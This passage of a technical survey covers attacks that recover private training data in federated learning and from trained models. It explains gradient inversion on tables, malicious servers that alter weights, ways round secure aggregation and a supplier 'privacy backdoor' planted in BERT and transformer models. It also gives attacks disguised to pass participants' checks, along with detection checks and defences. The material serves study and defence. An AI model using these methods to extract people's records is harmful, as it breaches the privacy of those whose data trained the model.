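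Both attacks need a fully connected layer followed by ReLU, and a batch with no more records than the layer has inputs or neurons. In most image classifiers they therefore recover only processed features, as division does. For tables, the number of inputs is often the tighter limit. If a table of house sales has 18 numerical columns, the attacks work only on batches of at most 18 records, however many neurons the network has.

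### Table records and the problem of checking them

*TabLeak* (Vero, Balunović and colleagues, 2022) attacks tables with a form of gradient matching that has no such limit on batch size. A table row mixes numbers, such as age, with categories, such as occupation. The attack represents each categorical entry as a list of probabilities, which it can adjust smoothly, and picks the most probable option at the end. It repeats the search from many random starts, lines up the records from the different runs and takes the median of each entry. On four datasets, it recovered 71% to 85% of the data in batches of 32.

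SPEAR is more accurate than TabLeak when SPEAR's conditions hold. Dimitrov and colleagues compared both attacks on batches of 16 records from Adult, a census dataset. TabLeak recovered 97% of the categorical entries, and SPEAR recovered all of them. The average error in the numerical entries was 4,923 for TabLeak and 20 for SPEAR.

To tell which table entries to trust without the originals, Vero and colleagues measure how far the repeated searches agree. For a column with k options, they compute the normalised entropy

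H = −(1/log k) Σ p_m log p_m

where p_m is the share of runs that gave option m. If 30 runs agree on a yes-or-no column, H is 0. If they split 27 to 3 it is 0.47, and if they split evenly it is 1. In batches of 128, this let the attacker select a quarter of the data that was well over 90% correct. But agreement is only indirect evidence, because every run may settle on the same wrong value.

A passive server can also run its reconstruction through the model and compare the resulting gradient with the real one. This is a weak check after gradient matching, because the search already tries to make the gradients agree. It is more informative for SPEAR, which also checks that the recovered records leave exactly the right neurons inactive. According to Diana and colleagues, SPEAR's reconstructions can be verified with high probability, but only if the batch is smaller than the number of inputs.

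### A certificate for recovered records

Diana and colleagues built an attack that certifies each record it recovers, but it requires an active server. The server gives every neuron in the first layer the same weights but a different bias, so each neuron responds only to records whose weighted sum of features exceeds its own threshold. Two neurons with neighbouring thresholds differ only in whether they respond to records between those thresholds, a region Diana and colleagues call a slice. The server rescales the two neurons' gradients and subtracts one from the other, which leaves a weighted sum of the records in the slice. If the slice contains only one record, dividing this result by the matching difference in the bias gradients gives that record exactly.

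To find out whether a slice holds one record or several, the server cuts it into thinner slices in the next round. It also redraws the last layer's weights at random, which changes each record's error signal. Suppose a slice contained records A and B, and their weighted sum was 2A + 3B. If the next round separates them, the server might receive 5A and 4B, and 2A + 3B is a weighted sum of those. If they are still together, it might receive 5A + 4B, and 2A + 3B is not a multiple of that. The old sum is therefore a weighted sum of the new ones only when every record has its own slice.

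Diana and colleagues prove that this test is correct with probability 1 if the records in the slice are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. As with DAGER, this requires enough dimensions, because the records cannot be linearly independent if a slice has more of them than the table has features. In their largest experiment, the first round alone made 999 slices for 2,048 records, or about two records per slice.

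That test used Californian census records, and the participant computed one gradient over all 2,048 records in every round. The server recovered every record within 11 rounds and certified them all by the twelfth, with no false reconstructions. An earlier attack by the same group had recovered nearly 1,000 correct records after four rounds, but they were mixed with about 430 false ones that the attacker couldn't identify. The new attack can also recover the value the model was learning to predict, here the person's income. It also recovered all the records from a dataset of house sales and from CIFAR-10. On smartphone motion data, rounding errors kept it from recovering everything.

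The certificate is less reliable when participants take several local steps, because training changes the weights and so moves the edges of the slices. Diana and colleagues tested this on 1,024 census records over 30 rounds. With one epoch in batches of 512, the server recovered about 804 records correctly but also accepted 182 false ones. With five epochs in batches of 128, it recovered about 259 and accepted 27 false ones. Across all the settings they tested, 3% to 20% of the records that passed the check were wrong.

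## Servers that alter the model to extract data

A large batch protects its records because the gradient adds their contributions together, and a passive server can't choose how they mix. But if a server picks the weights so that some neurons respond to only one record each, the update contains separate traces of those records even when the batch is large. Diana and colleagues attacked census tables this way. Earlier attacks used much the same method on photographs and text, and they differ in how much of the model the server must change and how much it must know about the data.

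### Sorting images by brightness

In *Robbing the Fed* (Fowl, Geiping and colleagues, 2021), the server inserts a fully connected layer at the front of an image classifier. The layer's neurons have a series of thresholds for a simple quantity, such as an image's average brightness. Diana and colleagues later used a series of thresholds in their attack on tabular data.

Suppose three images have brightness 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, and two neighbouring neurons have thresholds of 0.4 and 0.7. The first neuron responds to the 0.5 and 0.8 images, and the second responds only to the 0.8 image. If the later layers treat both neurons alike, the 0.8 image adds the same amount to both neurons' gradients. Subtracting the second gradient from the first removes that contribution and leaves the 0.5 image multiplied by its error signal. Dividing by the difference between the two bias gradients then gives the image.

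The server recovers an image exactly if no other image falls between the same two thresholds. With k equally likely intervals and n independent images, the chance of this for any one image is

(1 − 1/k)^(n−1)

For 128 intervals and 64 images, that is 61%. In a test of that size on ImageNet photographs with a ResNet-18, Fowl and colleagues recovered most of the batch almost perfectly. Their average PSNR was 75.8 dB, compared with 12.9 dB for Yin and colleagues' passive attack on batches of eight. The server needs to know only roughly how brightness varies across the participants' images, which it can estimate from a small collection of similar pictures.

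At 224 by 224 pixels, an inserted layer of 128 neurons needs about 19 million weights, more than an entire ordinary ResNet-18. A server needs far fewer to recover only one image. It sets two thresholds so that, on average, one image in the batch falls between them. For a large batch, the chance that exactly one does is about 37%, almost regardless of batch size. A larger batch therefore barely reduces the chance that somebody's image leaks, but it does make any particular image less likely to be the one. Fowl and colleagues recovered a single photograph this way from a batch of 16,384, in which each image had about a 1 in 45,000 chance of leaking. The result was an exact copy of a picture of a minibus, and they blanked out the number plate before publishing it.

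Fowl and colleagues also designed a variant for participants who take several local steps, since these steps move the thresholds. Each neuron in this variant responds only within its own interval, so the server doesn't need to subtract. When a participant split 64 images over eight local steps, the researchers could still match 70% of the images to their reconstructions.

### Neurons that seldom respond

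Boenisch and colleagues kept the architecture and changed only the weights. In a fully connected layer, they made half of each neuron's weights negative and the other half positive but slightly smaller. For most inputs the negative half contributes more than the positive half, so the neuron stays inactive. An input that does activate the neuron is often the only one in its batch to do so, and the server can then recover it by division. Each neuron has a different random arrangement of weights, so different neurons tend to pick out different records.

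Random weights also isolate some records by chance. The table shows the share of records that Boenisch and colleagues recovered exactly from batches of 100, using a layer of 1,000 neurons.

| Data | Random weights (passive server) | Modified weights |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 6% | 54% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 26% | 54% |
| ImageNet photographs | 22% | 46% |
| Film reviews | 25% | 65% |

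The figure for ImageNet rose to 58% with 3,000 neurons and fell to 29% with 1,000 neurons and batches of 200. About 100 suitable records are enough for the server to decide how much smaller to make the positive weights. It can collect them from the passive leak in an earlier round or use a public dataset with the same dimensions, which works better the closer the public data is to the participants' own.

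The attack needs each participant's update separately. When Boenisch and colleagues averaged the gradients of 20 batches of digits, the share recovered fell from 54% to 2%. The attack also works best when the fully connected layer comes first. In a convolutional network, the server must alter the earlier layers so that they pass the image on unchanged, and any layer that shrinks the image loses detail. Local training also undoes these alterations. In one convolutional network, ImageNet reconstructions were nearly exact after one local epoch and useless after two, though in a fully connected network, recovery of CIFAR-10 images stayed at around 60% through five epochs.

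### Magnifying one image's gradient

*Fishing for User Data in Large-Batch Federated Learning via Gradient Magnification* (Wen, Geiping and colleagues, 2022) describes an attack that changes only the last layer of a classifier, so it works on ordinary convolutional networks. The server picks a class, such as goldfish, and sets the last layer so that the model assigns that class a probability near zero for every image. It also removes the weights through which errors about other classes would reach the earlier layers. The near-zero probability is correct for images of anything else, so almost no error flows back from them, but for a goldfish the error is as large as it can be. Nearly all of the gradient in the earlier layers therefore comes from the goldfish images.

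If a batch contains several goldfish, the server separates them by a feature the network computes, much as Fowl and colleagues separate images by brightness. In a small federation, the server can query the same participant every round and move the threshold on that feature each time. Each query roughly halves the group, so isolating one image out of 256 took about eight rounds. On phones, where the server may never reach the same user twice, it first estimates the feature's distribution from some users and then tries once on each of the others. In a test on 100 such users with ten images each, Yuxin Wen and colleagues isolated exactly one image in 39% of attempts, several in 26% and none in 35%.

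After isolating the gradient of one image, the server still has to invert it. Yuxin Wen and colleagues used Geiping and colleagues' search for this. For batches of 32, the best image in each batch averaged 17.4 dB, compared with 14.0 dB without isolation. The gain is modest, and the results are far less accurate than the exact copies from the inserted layer. Isolating an image removes the protection of a large batch, but some networks may still resist inversion, as Valadi and colleagues found even for single images.

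Unusual images are the easiest to isolate. Among n images, isolating the one with the lowest value of the chosen feature takes about log n queries, while isolating one in the middle of the range takes about n log n. With 256 images, the first takes about 8 queries and the second about 2,000. Yuxin Wen and colleagues warn that the outliers may belong to under-represented groups, who would then have less privacy than everyone else.

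### What secure aggregation hides

Secure aggregation shows the server only the sum of the participants' updates. Commonly, each pair of participants agrees on a secret random number, which one adds to its update and the other subtracts. Suppose A, B and C have updates of 4, 7 and 1, and the secrets are 20 for A and B, 5 for A and C, and 9 for B and C.

- A sends 4 + 20 + 5 = 29.
- B sends 7 − 20 + 9 = −4.
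- C sends 1 − 5 − 9 = −13.

The three numbers add up to 12, the correct total, but reveal nothing else about the individual values. Real protocols do this for every entry of the update and still work if some participants drop out.

*Eluding Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning via Model Inconsistency* (Pasquini, Francati and Ateniese, 2021) distinguishes two benefits of secure aggregation. Adding many updates together obscures the individual records, and the sum doesn't show who contributed what. The narrow-interval attack of Fowl and colleagues removes the first benefit, since it works as well on the combined batch of many participants as on one large batch. It mostly preserves the second, because a server that recovers a photograph of a minibus doesn't learn whose photograph it is unless the image itself reveals that.

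### Different models for different participants

Pasquini and colleagues showed that a server can undo both benefits without breaking the cryptography. The security proof guarantees that the server learns only the sum, but it assumes that the server can't influence the numbers participants submit. In federated learning it can, because participants compute their updates from the model it sends them. A server can send the normal model to one participant, the target, and send everyone else a model that produces a zero gradient on any data. The sum then equals the target's update, however many participants there are. The server knows whose update it is and can apply any attack that needs an individual gradient. Boenisch and colleagues suggest sending the target their own modified weights at the same time.

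The target can't detect the attack because its own model behaves normally, but the other participants can, since a gradient of exactly zero almost never occurs in honest training. If they then refuse to complete the protocol, the server can't remove the masks from the target's update. Pasquini and colleagues also describe a less conspicuous version that affects only a few weights, but it reveals only narrower information, such as whether a particular picture is in the target's batch.

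The more reliable countermeasure is for participants to check that they all received the same model, as *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (2025) also recommends. They could exchange short fingerprints of the model, but the server normally relays their messages and could replace them, so participants must sign the fingerprints and have a trusted list of one another's keys. Pasquini and colleagues also propose computing the random masks from the model itself. The masks then cancel only if everyone has the same model, and otherwise the server receives noise. This adds no round of communication, but it also relies on trusted keys. Neither method suits systems that deliberately combine updates from different versions of the model.

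A server can still send the same manipulated model to everyone, as in Fowl and colleagues' attack. The check is useful even then, because it forces the server to show that model to every participant, including any with the skill to inspect it.

### A tampered model from a supplier

Many developers fine-tune a model trained by someone else on their own data. *Privacy Backdoors* (Feng and Tramèr, 2024) shows that the supplier of such a model can be the attacker instead of a malicious server. The supplier tampers with the weights once, never sees a gradient, and later extracts training examples from the fine-tuned weights.

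A supplier who cannot see the gradients has to make a captured example survive thousands of later training steps. Feng and Tramèr do this with neurons that work only once. Each neuron responds to very few inputs, and the first one that triggers it produces a large error. The training step then changes the neuron's weights by −ηδx and its bias by −ηδ, where x is the input, δ the error signal and η the learning rate. This change is large enough that the neuron never responds again, so x stays in the weights. After training, the supplier subtracts the original weights from the final ones and divides the difference by the change in the bias to recover x.

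A trap neuron fails to shut down if the model happens to classify the triggering example correctly. With C classes, the chance is about 1/C, or 0.1% for ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Neurons that fail to shut down can ruin a transformer, the kind of network behind most current language models, so Feng and Tramèr planted fewer traps than there were classes. They recovered dozens of training examples from two fine-tuned transformers, an image classifier and a BERT text classifier. The images were greyscale but recognisable, and some of the text questions matched the originals almost word for word.

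The attack requires the developer to retrain all of the weights, and Feng and Tramèr left methods that need less computation, such as LoRA, for later work. The tampering also reduces accuracy. They report only fine-tuning runs in which the model remained useful, because they reasoned that a developer would notice a failed run and try again. The attacker normally needs the final weights to read the examples, but for one small network they also read the examples by sending the model fewer than 10,000 queries.

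*Privacy Backdoors: Enhancing Membership Inference through Poisoning Pre-trained Models* (2024) proposes that the original developers publish checksums, so that anyone who downloads a model can confirm their copy is unaltered. This would catch a tampered re-upload of a well-known model, but not tampering by the original developer.

### Whether participants can notice

Du and colleagues object that participants could see the tampering, and this is a strong objection to the attacks known by 2022. Researchers who designed these attacks make the same criticism of each other's work. Boenisch and colleagues call the inserted layer inherently detectable because many of its neurons have identical weights, and they say the same of the zeros that Yuxin Wen and colleagues' attack puts in the last layer.

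In *Hiding in Plain Sight*, Garov, Dimitrov and colleagues (2023) tested the objection that participants could notice a server's changes to the model, and agreed with much of it. A large fully connected layer at the front of an image classifier is obvious. A server that avoids adding one has to make the convolutional layers simply pass the image through, which means rewriting about 98% of the weights in a ResNet-18. For attacks that isolate one example's gradient, they proposed a check that a participant can run before sending anything. For each layer, it divides the size of the largest single-example gradient by the sum of the sizes of the others. Four examples with gradients of sizes 9, 1, 1 and 1 give a ratio of 3, whereas 64 equal ones give 1/63. The attack succeeded only when the ratio was unusually high. Models that haven't been tampered with sometimes fail the check too, but Garov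 and colleagues consider this useful because such a model does expose one of the examples.

"Hiding in Plain Sight: Disguising Data Stealing Attacks in Federated Learning" disputes that every active attack must be conspicuous. In its attack, SEER, the server trains the shared model together with a secret decoder, using similar data of its own, rather than setting weights by hand. The decoder can then extract one image from the combined gradient. The paper reports recovering images from batches of up to 512, and also under secure aggregation, while the model passed the checks that had exposed earlier attacks.

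In November 2025, Carletti, Foggia and colleagues (2025), in *On the Detectability of Active Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning*, tested SEER and three other attacks that their inventors had presented as stealthy or that nobody had examined for detectability. They gave participants three checks:

- The weight check looks for layers whose neurons are nearly identical or whose biases are in perfect order, which ordinary training almost never produces.
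- The loss check runs the new model and the participant's previous one on the participant's own data and looks for sudden jumps in the loss.
- The gradient check compares the same two models and looks for a collapse in the size of the gradients.

The checks were tested in simulated federations of 10 and 100 participants, covering 22 combinations of attack, dataset and network, with ten runs of each. They caught every attack. The false alarm rate was below 1% in 19 of the combinations, but in two of those with ten participants it was 34% and 24%. Stricter conditions for raising an alarm cut these two rates to about 4% while still catching nearly every attack. Even at 4%, false alarms can outnumber real ones if attacks are rare. If a server attacked in 4 rounds out of 200, a participant would get about eight false alarms along with the four real ones. Skipping a dozen rounds may do little harm,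 but the participant couldn't accuse the server on that evidence.

The loss and gradient checks require the participant to keep its previous model, which might be many rounds old. In tests of SEER and one other attack, Carletti and colleagues still separated attack rounds from honest ones almost perfectly when only 30% of participants took part in each round. The loss check took one to three seconds on a data-centre graphics processor, and the gradient check took longer. Both would be slower on a phone.

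These results refute the claim that the four attacks are undetectable in practice. They don't show that future attacks will be detectable, because none of the four was designed to evade these checks. Carletti and colleagues say that a future attacker would also have to keep the model's behaviour consistent with honest training. It is unclear how much data an attacker could extract under that constraint.

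A participant that suspects the server has tampered with the weights can decline to send an update, even without proof. As Boenisch and colleagues argued, detection can't be certain, because a participant never sees the others' data and so can't prove that the weights didn't come from honest training.

### Who could inspect the model

All of these checks require someone on the participant's side to run them. Hospital engineers can do this more easily than phone owners, because a hospital takes part in every round and always has a recent model to compare with. It can also ask the other sites whether they received the same model. But it has to check every round because, as Boenisch and colleagues point out, a server can attack in a few rounds and follow the protocol in the rest. Phone owners can run only the checks built into the software, and the same is true of hospitals that run the coordinator's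 software without examining it.

Federated learning offers little protection against a dishonest company that writes both the server and the app, even without these attacks. The company could change the app to upload the photographs directly, and it would also control any check inside the app. The threat model is more realistic when the attacker controls the server but not the app, as a rogue employee or an intruder might. Yuxin Wen and colleagues imagine a company that adopts federated learning publicly, perhaps to comply with privacy law, while the phone's operating system confines the training to a secure environment. The company can't simply upload the data, but it still chooses the model weights sent to the phone.

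Fowl and colleagues describe a similar division, in which one organisation provides the federated learning software and others use it to train their own models on people's devices. These other organisations can choose the architecture and weights but can't alter the code on the device. The provider could protect users by checking every model before passing it on. Du and colleagues' objection holds in this arrangement if the provider runs those checks.

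## Recovering training examples from a finished classifier

Someone who downloads a published model has its final weights, the result of thousands of training steps, but no gradients to invert. Individual training examples can sometimes be recovered from those weights, even without the traps that a supplier plants in Feng and Tramèr's attack. In *Reconstructing Training Data from Trained Neural Networks*, Haim, Yehudai and colleagues (2022) recovered dozens of recognisable training images from the weights of small image classifiers that nobody had tampered with. Their attack relies on the fact that, if training continues long enough, the weights of some networks approach a weighted sum of gradients at some of the training examples.

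### The maximum-margin condition

Suppose a classifier distinguishes animals from vehicles. For an image x it outputs one number, Φ(θ; x), where θ is the list of all its weights. A positive output means an animal and a negative output means a vehicle. Training example i is an image x_i with a label y_i, +1 for an animal and −1 for a vehicle. The product y_i Φ(θ; x_i) is positive if the classifier is right about x_i, and it grows as x_i gets further from the boundary between the classes.

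The usual loss for such a classifier is log(1 + e^(−q)), where q is that product. The loss never quite reaches zero, so the weights keep growing even after the classifier gets every example right. By then, an example's effect on each weight update is roughly proportional to e^(−q), so an example with q = 5 has about 150 times the effect of one with q = 10. The examples nearest the boundary eventually contribute almost everything that training adds to the weights, and the starting weights become negligible by comparison.

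Kaifeng Lyu and Jian Li, and later Ziwei Ji and Matus Telgarsky, proved a precise version of this. They showed that the weights approach the direction of a solution to the following problem:

minimise ½‖θ‖² subject to y_i Φ(θ; x_i) ≥ 1 for every i

This asks for the smallest weights that keep every example at least a fixed margin from the boundary. The theorem guarantees only a stationary point of the problem, which need not be the best solution, but every such point satisfies

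θ = Σ_i λ_i y_i ∇_θ Φ(θ; x_i)

Here ∇_θ Φ(θ; x_i) is the gradient of the output with respect to the weights at example i, and λ_i measures how much that example counts. No λ_i is negative, and λ_i is zero unless the example lies on the margin, where y_i Φ(θ; x_i) = 1.

The condition is easy to check for a linear classifier with two weights. Its output is w·x, so the gradient of the output with respect to the weights is x. Suppose the training examples are (1, 0) with label +1, (0, 1) with label −1, and (3, −2) with label +1. The smallest weights that give all three a margin of at least 1 are w = (1, −1), with outputs of 1, −1 and 5. The first two examples are on the margin, each with λ = 1, and (1, 0) − (0, 1) = (1, −1), as the condition requires. The example (3, −2) has λ = 0 and does not affect the weights.

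The theorem applies to homogeneous networks, in which multiplying every weight by a constant multiplies the output by a fixed power of that constant. ReLU networks qualify if they have no skip connections and no biases after the first layer. The theorem also assumes infinitely small training steps, unlimited training time and a network that eventually classifies every example correctly, so real training can only approximate the condition.

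### Searching for images that satisfy the condition

Haim and colleagues use the equation in reverse. The attacker knows the architecture and the weights θ, and looks for images that could have produced them:

minimise ‖θ − Σ_i λ_i y_i ∇_θ Φ(θ; x_i)‖² + penalties, over x_1, …, x_m and λ_1, …, λ_m

One penalty applies to negative values of λ_i and the other to pixel values outside the known range, which was −1 to 1 in the experiments. The search works like gradient matching, with the final weights in place of a participant's gradient. The attacker needs only an upper limit on the number of training examples. If the number of candidates m is at least twice the true number, and half of the candidates have each label, the candidates can include every training example however the labels were divided. Surplus candidates can have λ_i = 0 or duplicate a real example.

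In a small demonstration, researchers trained a network on 20 points on a circle, with alternating labels. The search started from 100 random points, used no prior, and recovered all 20 training points with slight errors.

For their image experiments, Haim and colleagues used small pictures of handwritten digits, which the network sorted into odd and even, and small CIFAR-10 photographs, which it sorted into animals and vehicles. The main network was fully connected, with two hidden layers of 1,000 neurons. With CIFAR-10 images it has about 4.1 million weights, and 500 images have about 1.5 million pixel values, so the condition gives more equations than unknowns. They trained the network on all the images at once for a million epochs, starting the first layer from unusually small weights. The networks trained on 500 images classified 88% of new digits and 78% of new photographs correctly.

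They ran the search 100 times per network with different settings, and each run took about half an hour. For 500 training images, this produced 100,000 candidates, many of them noise. The 45 best results for each dataset were somewhat noisy but clearly showed the same digits or photographs as the originals. By comparison, ordinary model inversion produced blurred class averages, and no more than three or four training images were visible in the first layer's weights.

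Haim and colleagues found these successes by averaging the candidates closest to each training image, which an attacker couldn't do without the originals. Almost all the good reconstructions were of images on the margin, as the theorem implies. With so many candidates, some could resemble training images by chance, but chance matches should be about as common for images far from the boundary as for images near it. The pattern is therefore fairly strong evidence that the information came from the weights.

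Some of the theorem's conditions mattered less than others. The attack still worked on a network with biases in every layer, on one trained in batches of 50, and on networks trained for only 10,000 epochs. Reconstructions were much worse with ordinary starting weights, even for training sets of 10 or 50 images. Quality also fell as the training set grew, and the largest set tested had 1,000 images. The attack failed on convolutional networks, although the theorem covers them.

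### More classes and ordinary starting weights

Buzaglo, Haim and colleagues (2023), in *Deconstructing Data Reconstruction*, removed several of these restrictions. For a classifier with more than two classes, they measured an example's distance from the boundary as the score of the correct class minus the highest score among the other classes. Giving each example a separate λ for every other class is closer to the theory, but it creates many more unknowns, and that version of the search failed.

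Networks with more classes were easier to attack. From networks trained on 500 CIFAR-10 images, Buzaglo and colleagues got 40 good reconstructions with two classes and 101 with ten. They suggest that more classes create more boundaries, so more examples lie close to a boundary. However, the ten-class network classified only 32% of new images correctly, because it was trained on just 50 examples per class.

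Unusually small starting weights were the least realistic requirement of the original attack. Buzaglo and colleagues found that weight decay, a standard technique for limiting overfitting, makes them unnecessary. Weight decay adds a penalty of ½κ‖θ‖² to the loss, where κ sets its strength. Once training settles, the gradient of the total is zero, which means that

θ = −(1/κ) Σ_i ℓ′_i ∇_θ Φ(θ; x_i)

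where ℓ′_i is the slope of the loss with respect to the output for example i. The weights are again a weighted sum of gradients at the training examples. This derivation doesn't need a homogeneous network, unlimited training or a classification task. Examples that the model fits badly have the steepest loss and so count most.

The one-weight model that predicts wx can serve as a check. Suppose the training record is x = 2 with the correct answer 1, the loss is ½(wx − 1)² and κ is 1. Training settles at w = 0.4, where the prediction is 0.8 and the slope of the loss with respect to the prediction is −0.2, and 0.2 × 2 equals the weight, 0.4. But a record of x = 0.5 with the same correct answer also leaves the weight at 0.4, since the prediction is then 0.2, the slope is −0.8, and 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. An attacker therefore can't tell from the weight alone which of the two records was used. A larger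 network gives the attacker many more equations, but they may not be enough to determine the training data.

Buzaglo and colleagues recovered images from networks that had ordinary starting weights and were trained with weight decay. At some settings, they recovered more images from these networks than from the specially initialised ones. They also recovered images from models trained to predict numbers instead of classes, and from a small network with one convolutional layer.

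Their largest experiment used 5,000 images from CIFAR-100. *Reconstructing Training Data from Multiclass Neural Networks* (Buzaglo, Haim and colleagues, 2023), an earlier and shorter paper, gives the details. The table compares this experiment with the two smaller ones. A reconstruction counts as good if its SSIM was above 0.4.

| Training images | Classes | Neurons per hidden layer | Good reconstructions | Share of training set |
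|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 2 | 1,000 | 40 | 8% |
| 500 | 10 | 1,000 | 101 | 20% |
| 5,000 | 100 | 10,000 | A few dozen | About 1% |

The network trained on 5,000 images had about 130 million weights, more than eight times the number of pixel values in its training set, and most of the images were on or close to the margin. The attack still recovered only about 1% of them, so neither the number of equations nor distance from the boundary explains most of the failures. Buzaglo and colleagues think a better search might recover many more.

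### Choosing candidates without the originals

Developers often use a large public model to turn each photograph into a list of features, called an embedding, and then train a small classifier on the embeddings. This is much more common than training a fully connected network on raw pixels. In *Reconstructing Training Data From Real-World Models Trained with Transfer Learning*, Oz, Yehudai and colleagues (2024) attacked classifiers of this type. Each classifier had one hidden layer of 500 neurons, took embeddings of 768 numbers, and was trained on 100 photographs, either of food or of animals and plants, at 224 by 224 pixels. Despite the small training sets, most of the two-class models classified over 95% of new photographs correctly.

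The attack first searches for embeddings that satisfy the weight-decay version of the condition, then looks for an image that the public model would turn into each recovered embedding. Many of the results clearly resembled particular training photographs, but their quality depended heavily on the public model. For embeddings from CLIP, an OpenAI model, Oz and colleagues used an image generator for the second step. It produced natural-looking pictures, but sometimes they showed only the same kind of thing as the original, such as a different plate of the same dish.

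The second stage takes about half an hour to convert each candidate embedding into an image, and the first stage yields at least 25,000 candidates, so converting them all would take one graphics processor more than a year. Oz and colleagues noticed that candidates close to a real training example tend to cluster, because many separate searches end near it. They grouped 25,000 candidates by similarity, averaged each of the 45 largest groups and converted only those averages, which takes about a day. Many of the resulting images resembled training photographs. The attacker can do this without the original photographs, which removes one of the main objections to the earlier experiments. But as with Vero and colleagues' tables, agreement between searches is only indirect evidence that a reconstruction matches real training data.

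The attack worked on classifiers that hadn't been trained excessively. In one test, the number of recoverable examples rose after about 1,000 training steps and began to level off at about 2,000, while accuracy on new photographs was still improving at 10,000. But the attack performed poorly on classifiers with a single linear layer, which are common in this kind of work, and it is known to do much worse without weight decay. Oz and colleagues therefore suggest simpler classifiers, larger training sets or training without weight decay as precautions, though some may reduce accuracy and may not stop later attacks.

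The 5,000 CIFAR-100 images are still the largest training set in these experiments. *ImpMIA* (Golbari, Wasserman and colleagues, February 2026) reports that reconstruction attacks based on this condition had reached at most a few thousand examples and worked mostly on simple fully connected networks. Oz and colleagues' images have a higher resolution, but the part of the model they attacked has only about 385,000 weights. A few hundred examples is a tiny training set for a commercial image classifier but not for a medical study. The multiple sclerosis project had 512 scans, although a network that outlines lesions is a very different target from these small classifiers.

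### Merging and splitting examples

Haim and colleagues said it was unclear why their search found real training images, since nothing guaranteed that the condition had only one solution. Refael, Smorodinsky and colleagues (2025), in *No Prior, No Leakage*, proved that it can have infinitely many. Their argument starts from activation patterns. An input's activation pattern is the list of neurons that are active for it. For all inputs with the same pattern, the gradient of a ReLU network's output has the form

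∇_θ Φ(θ; x) = Ax + c

where A and c don't depend on x. If several training examples have the same pattern and the same label, they affect the condition only through the sum of their λ values and the λ-weighted sum of their inputs. Any other examples with that pattern, that label and the same two sums would fit just as well.

Suppose (1, 0) has weight λ = 1 and (0, 1) has weight λ = 3. Together they contribute

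1 × [A(1, 0) + c] + 3 × [A(0, 1) + c] = A(1, 3) + 4c

The single point (0.25, 0.75) with weight 4 makes the same contribution, because 4 × (0.25, 0.75) = (1, 3). An attacker who knows only the network's weights can't tell whether the training set contained the two original points or their weighted average. If the points were photographs, the average would be a blend of the two.

Splitting reverses this by replacing a point x of weight λ with two points, x + αν and x − βν, where ν is any direction and α and β are distances. Their weights are λβ/(α + β) and λα/(α + β), so the nearer point gets more weight and the weighted sum stays the same. For example, (0.25, 0.75) with weight 4 could become (0.35, 0.65) and (0.15, 0.85) with weight 2 each. The condition still holds as long as both new points keep the original activation pattern and classification.

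The new points must keep the pattern, which normally limits how far apart they can be. Refael and colleagues proved that this limit disappears for networks with one hidden layer if some direction is perpendicular to every training example. Under the maximum-margin condition, each neuron's weights are a weighted sum of training examples, so they are also perpendicular to that direction, and moving an input along it doesn't change any neuron's output. Every example can therefore be split into two points arbitrarily far from the real training set, with all the new points still on the margin.

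Such a direction always exists if there are fewer examples than input values, as with 500 photographs of 3,072 values each. In images of handwritten digits, for example, some pixels near the edge are always black. A false training set could give one of those pixels a value of 1,000 in one image and −1,000 in its partner, and the network's weights would be consistent with that set.

Refael and colleagues also covered networks that satisfy the condition only approximately. For data that are nearly flat in some direction, examples can split further as the network gets closer to the condition. They conclude that networks trained more extensively are less susceptible to the attack, but Haim's and Oz's teams both found that longer training helped the attacker. The theorems show how far away a false solution can be, but not how often a search ends at one, so the measurements are better evidence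 for the networks tested so far.

### Two tests of the objection

Refael and colleagues tested whether searches actually end at false solutions. They placed 500 random points on a sphere of radius 1 in 784 dimensions and trained a network with 1,000 hidden neurons to sort them into two classes. They then attacked the network several times, starting the candidates on spheres of different radii to represent attackers with better or worse estimates of the data's scale. Every run ended with an objective value between 330 and 332, but the five best reconstructions in each run were further from the training points, on average, when the starting radius was further from the true one.

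An attacker who sees only the objective's value would have no reason to prefer the accurate runs. It is less clear whether the inaccurate runs found false training sets of the kind the theorems describe, because Refael and colleagues don't report the objective's value at the real training points. If that value is close to zero, all the runs stopped far short of a solution, and the experiment illustrates a weak search rather than a lack of information in the weights.

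The other test used CIFAR-10 images shifted by a constant that the attacker didn't know. After a shift of 0.5, the reconstructions kept only vague features of a few training images, and after a shift of 5 the attack failed entirely. The reconstructions looked like averages of several images, as would be expected from merging. Refael and colleagues suggest that developers could protect training data by adding a secret shift to it before training.

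They did not train a network on shifted images for this test, however. They took Haim and colleagues' trained network and changed each first-layer bias from b to b − w·u, where w is the neuron's weights and u is the shift. The edited network treats shifted images exactly as the original treated unshifted ones, and Refael and colleagues consider this equivalent to retraining. But the two are not equivalent for the attack. Under the maximum-margin condition, a first-layer neuron has

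w = Σ_i c_i x_i and b = Σ_i c_i

where c_i combines the example's λ, its label and the neuron's influence on the output. If every x_i becomes x_i + u and the c_i stay the same, the sum for w grows by bu, yet the edit leaves w unchanged. In general, then, the edited network doesn't satisfy the condition at the shifted images. The attack may have failed because the real training set was no longer a solution, in which case the test says little about a network trained on shifted data.

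Refael and colleagues concede that their defences don't provably prevent reconstruction, because an attacker might infer the range of the data from the model itself. An attacker might do this using the same two sums. Dividing w by b gives a combination of the training images whose coefficients add up to 1, so adding a constant to every image adds the same constant to this ratio at every neuron. The attacker could probably estimate the shift by comparing many neurons.

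### How much an ordinary prior rules out

For photographs, attackers already know the prior that Refael and colleagues remove, because image formats fix the range of pixel values. Haim and colleagues used that range both to choose their starting candidates and to penalise impossible ones. An attacker who knows the range can reject a false digit with a pixel value of 1,000. The objection is therefore little reason to think an ordinary image classifier is safe, although it may matter more for laboratory measurements or other data whose scale an outsider can't guess.

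Even without a known range, an attacker could remove displacements like the one in the digit example. The displacement is perpendicular to the first layer's weights, so the attacker could project each candidate onto the span of those weights, and the condition would still hold. DAGER similarly tests tokens against the span of a gradient.

Neither a pixel range nor the span rules out blends, since the average of two valid photographs also has valid pixel values. But two examples can merge only if they activate exactly the same neurons, which is hard for two different photographs to do in a network with 2,000 hidden neurons. That may be part of the reason Haim and colleagues recovered separate images instead of blends, but nobody has established this.

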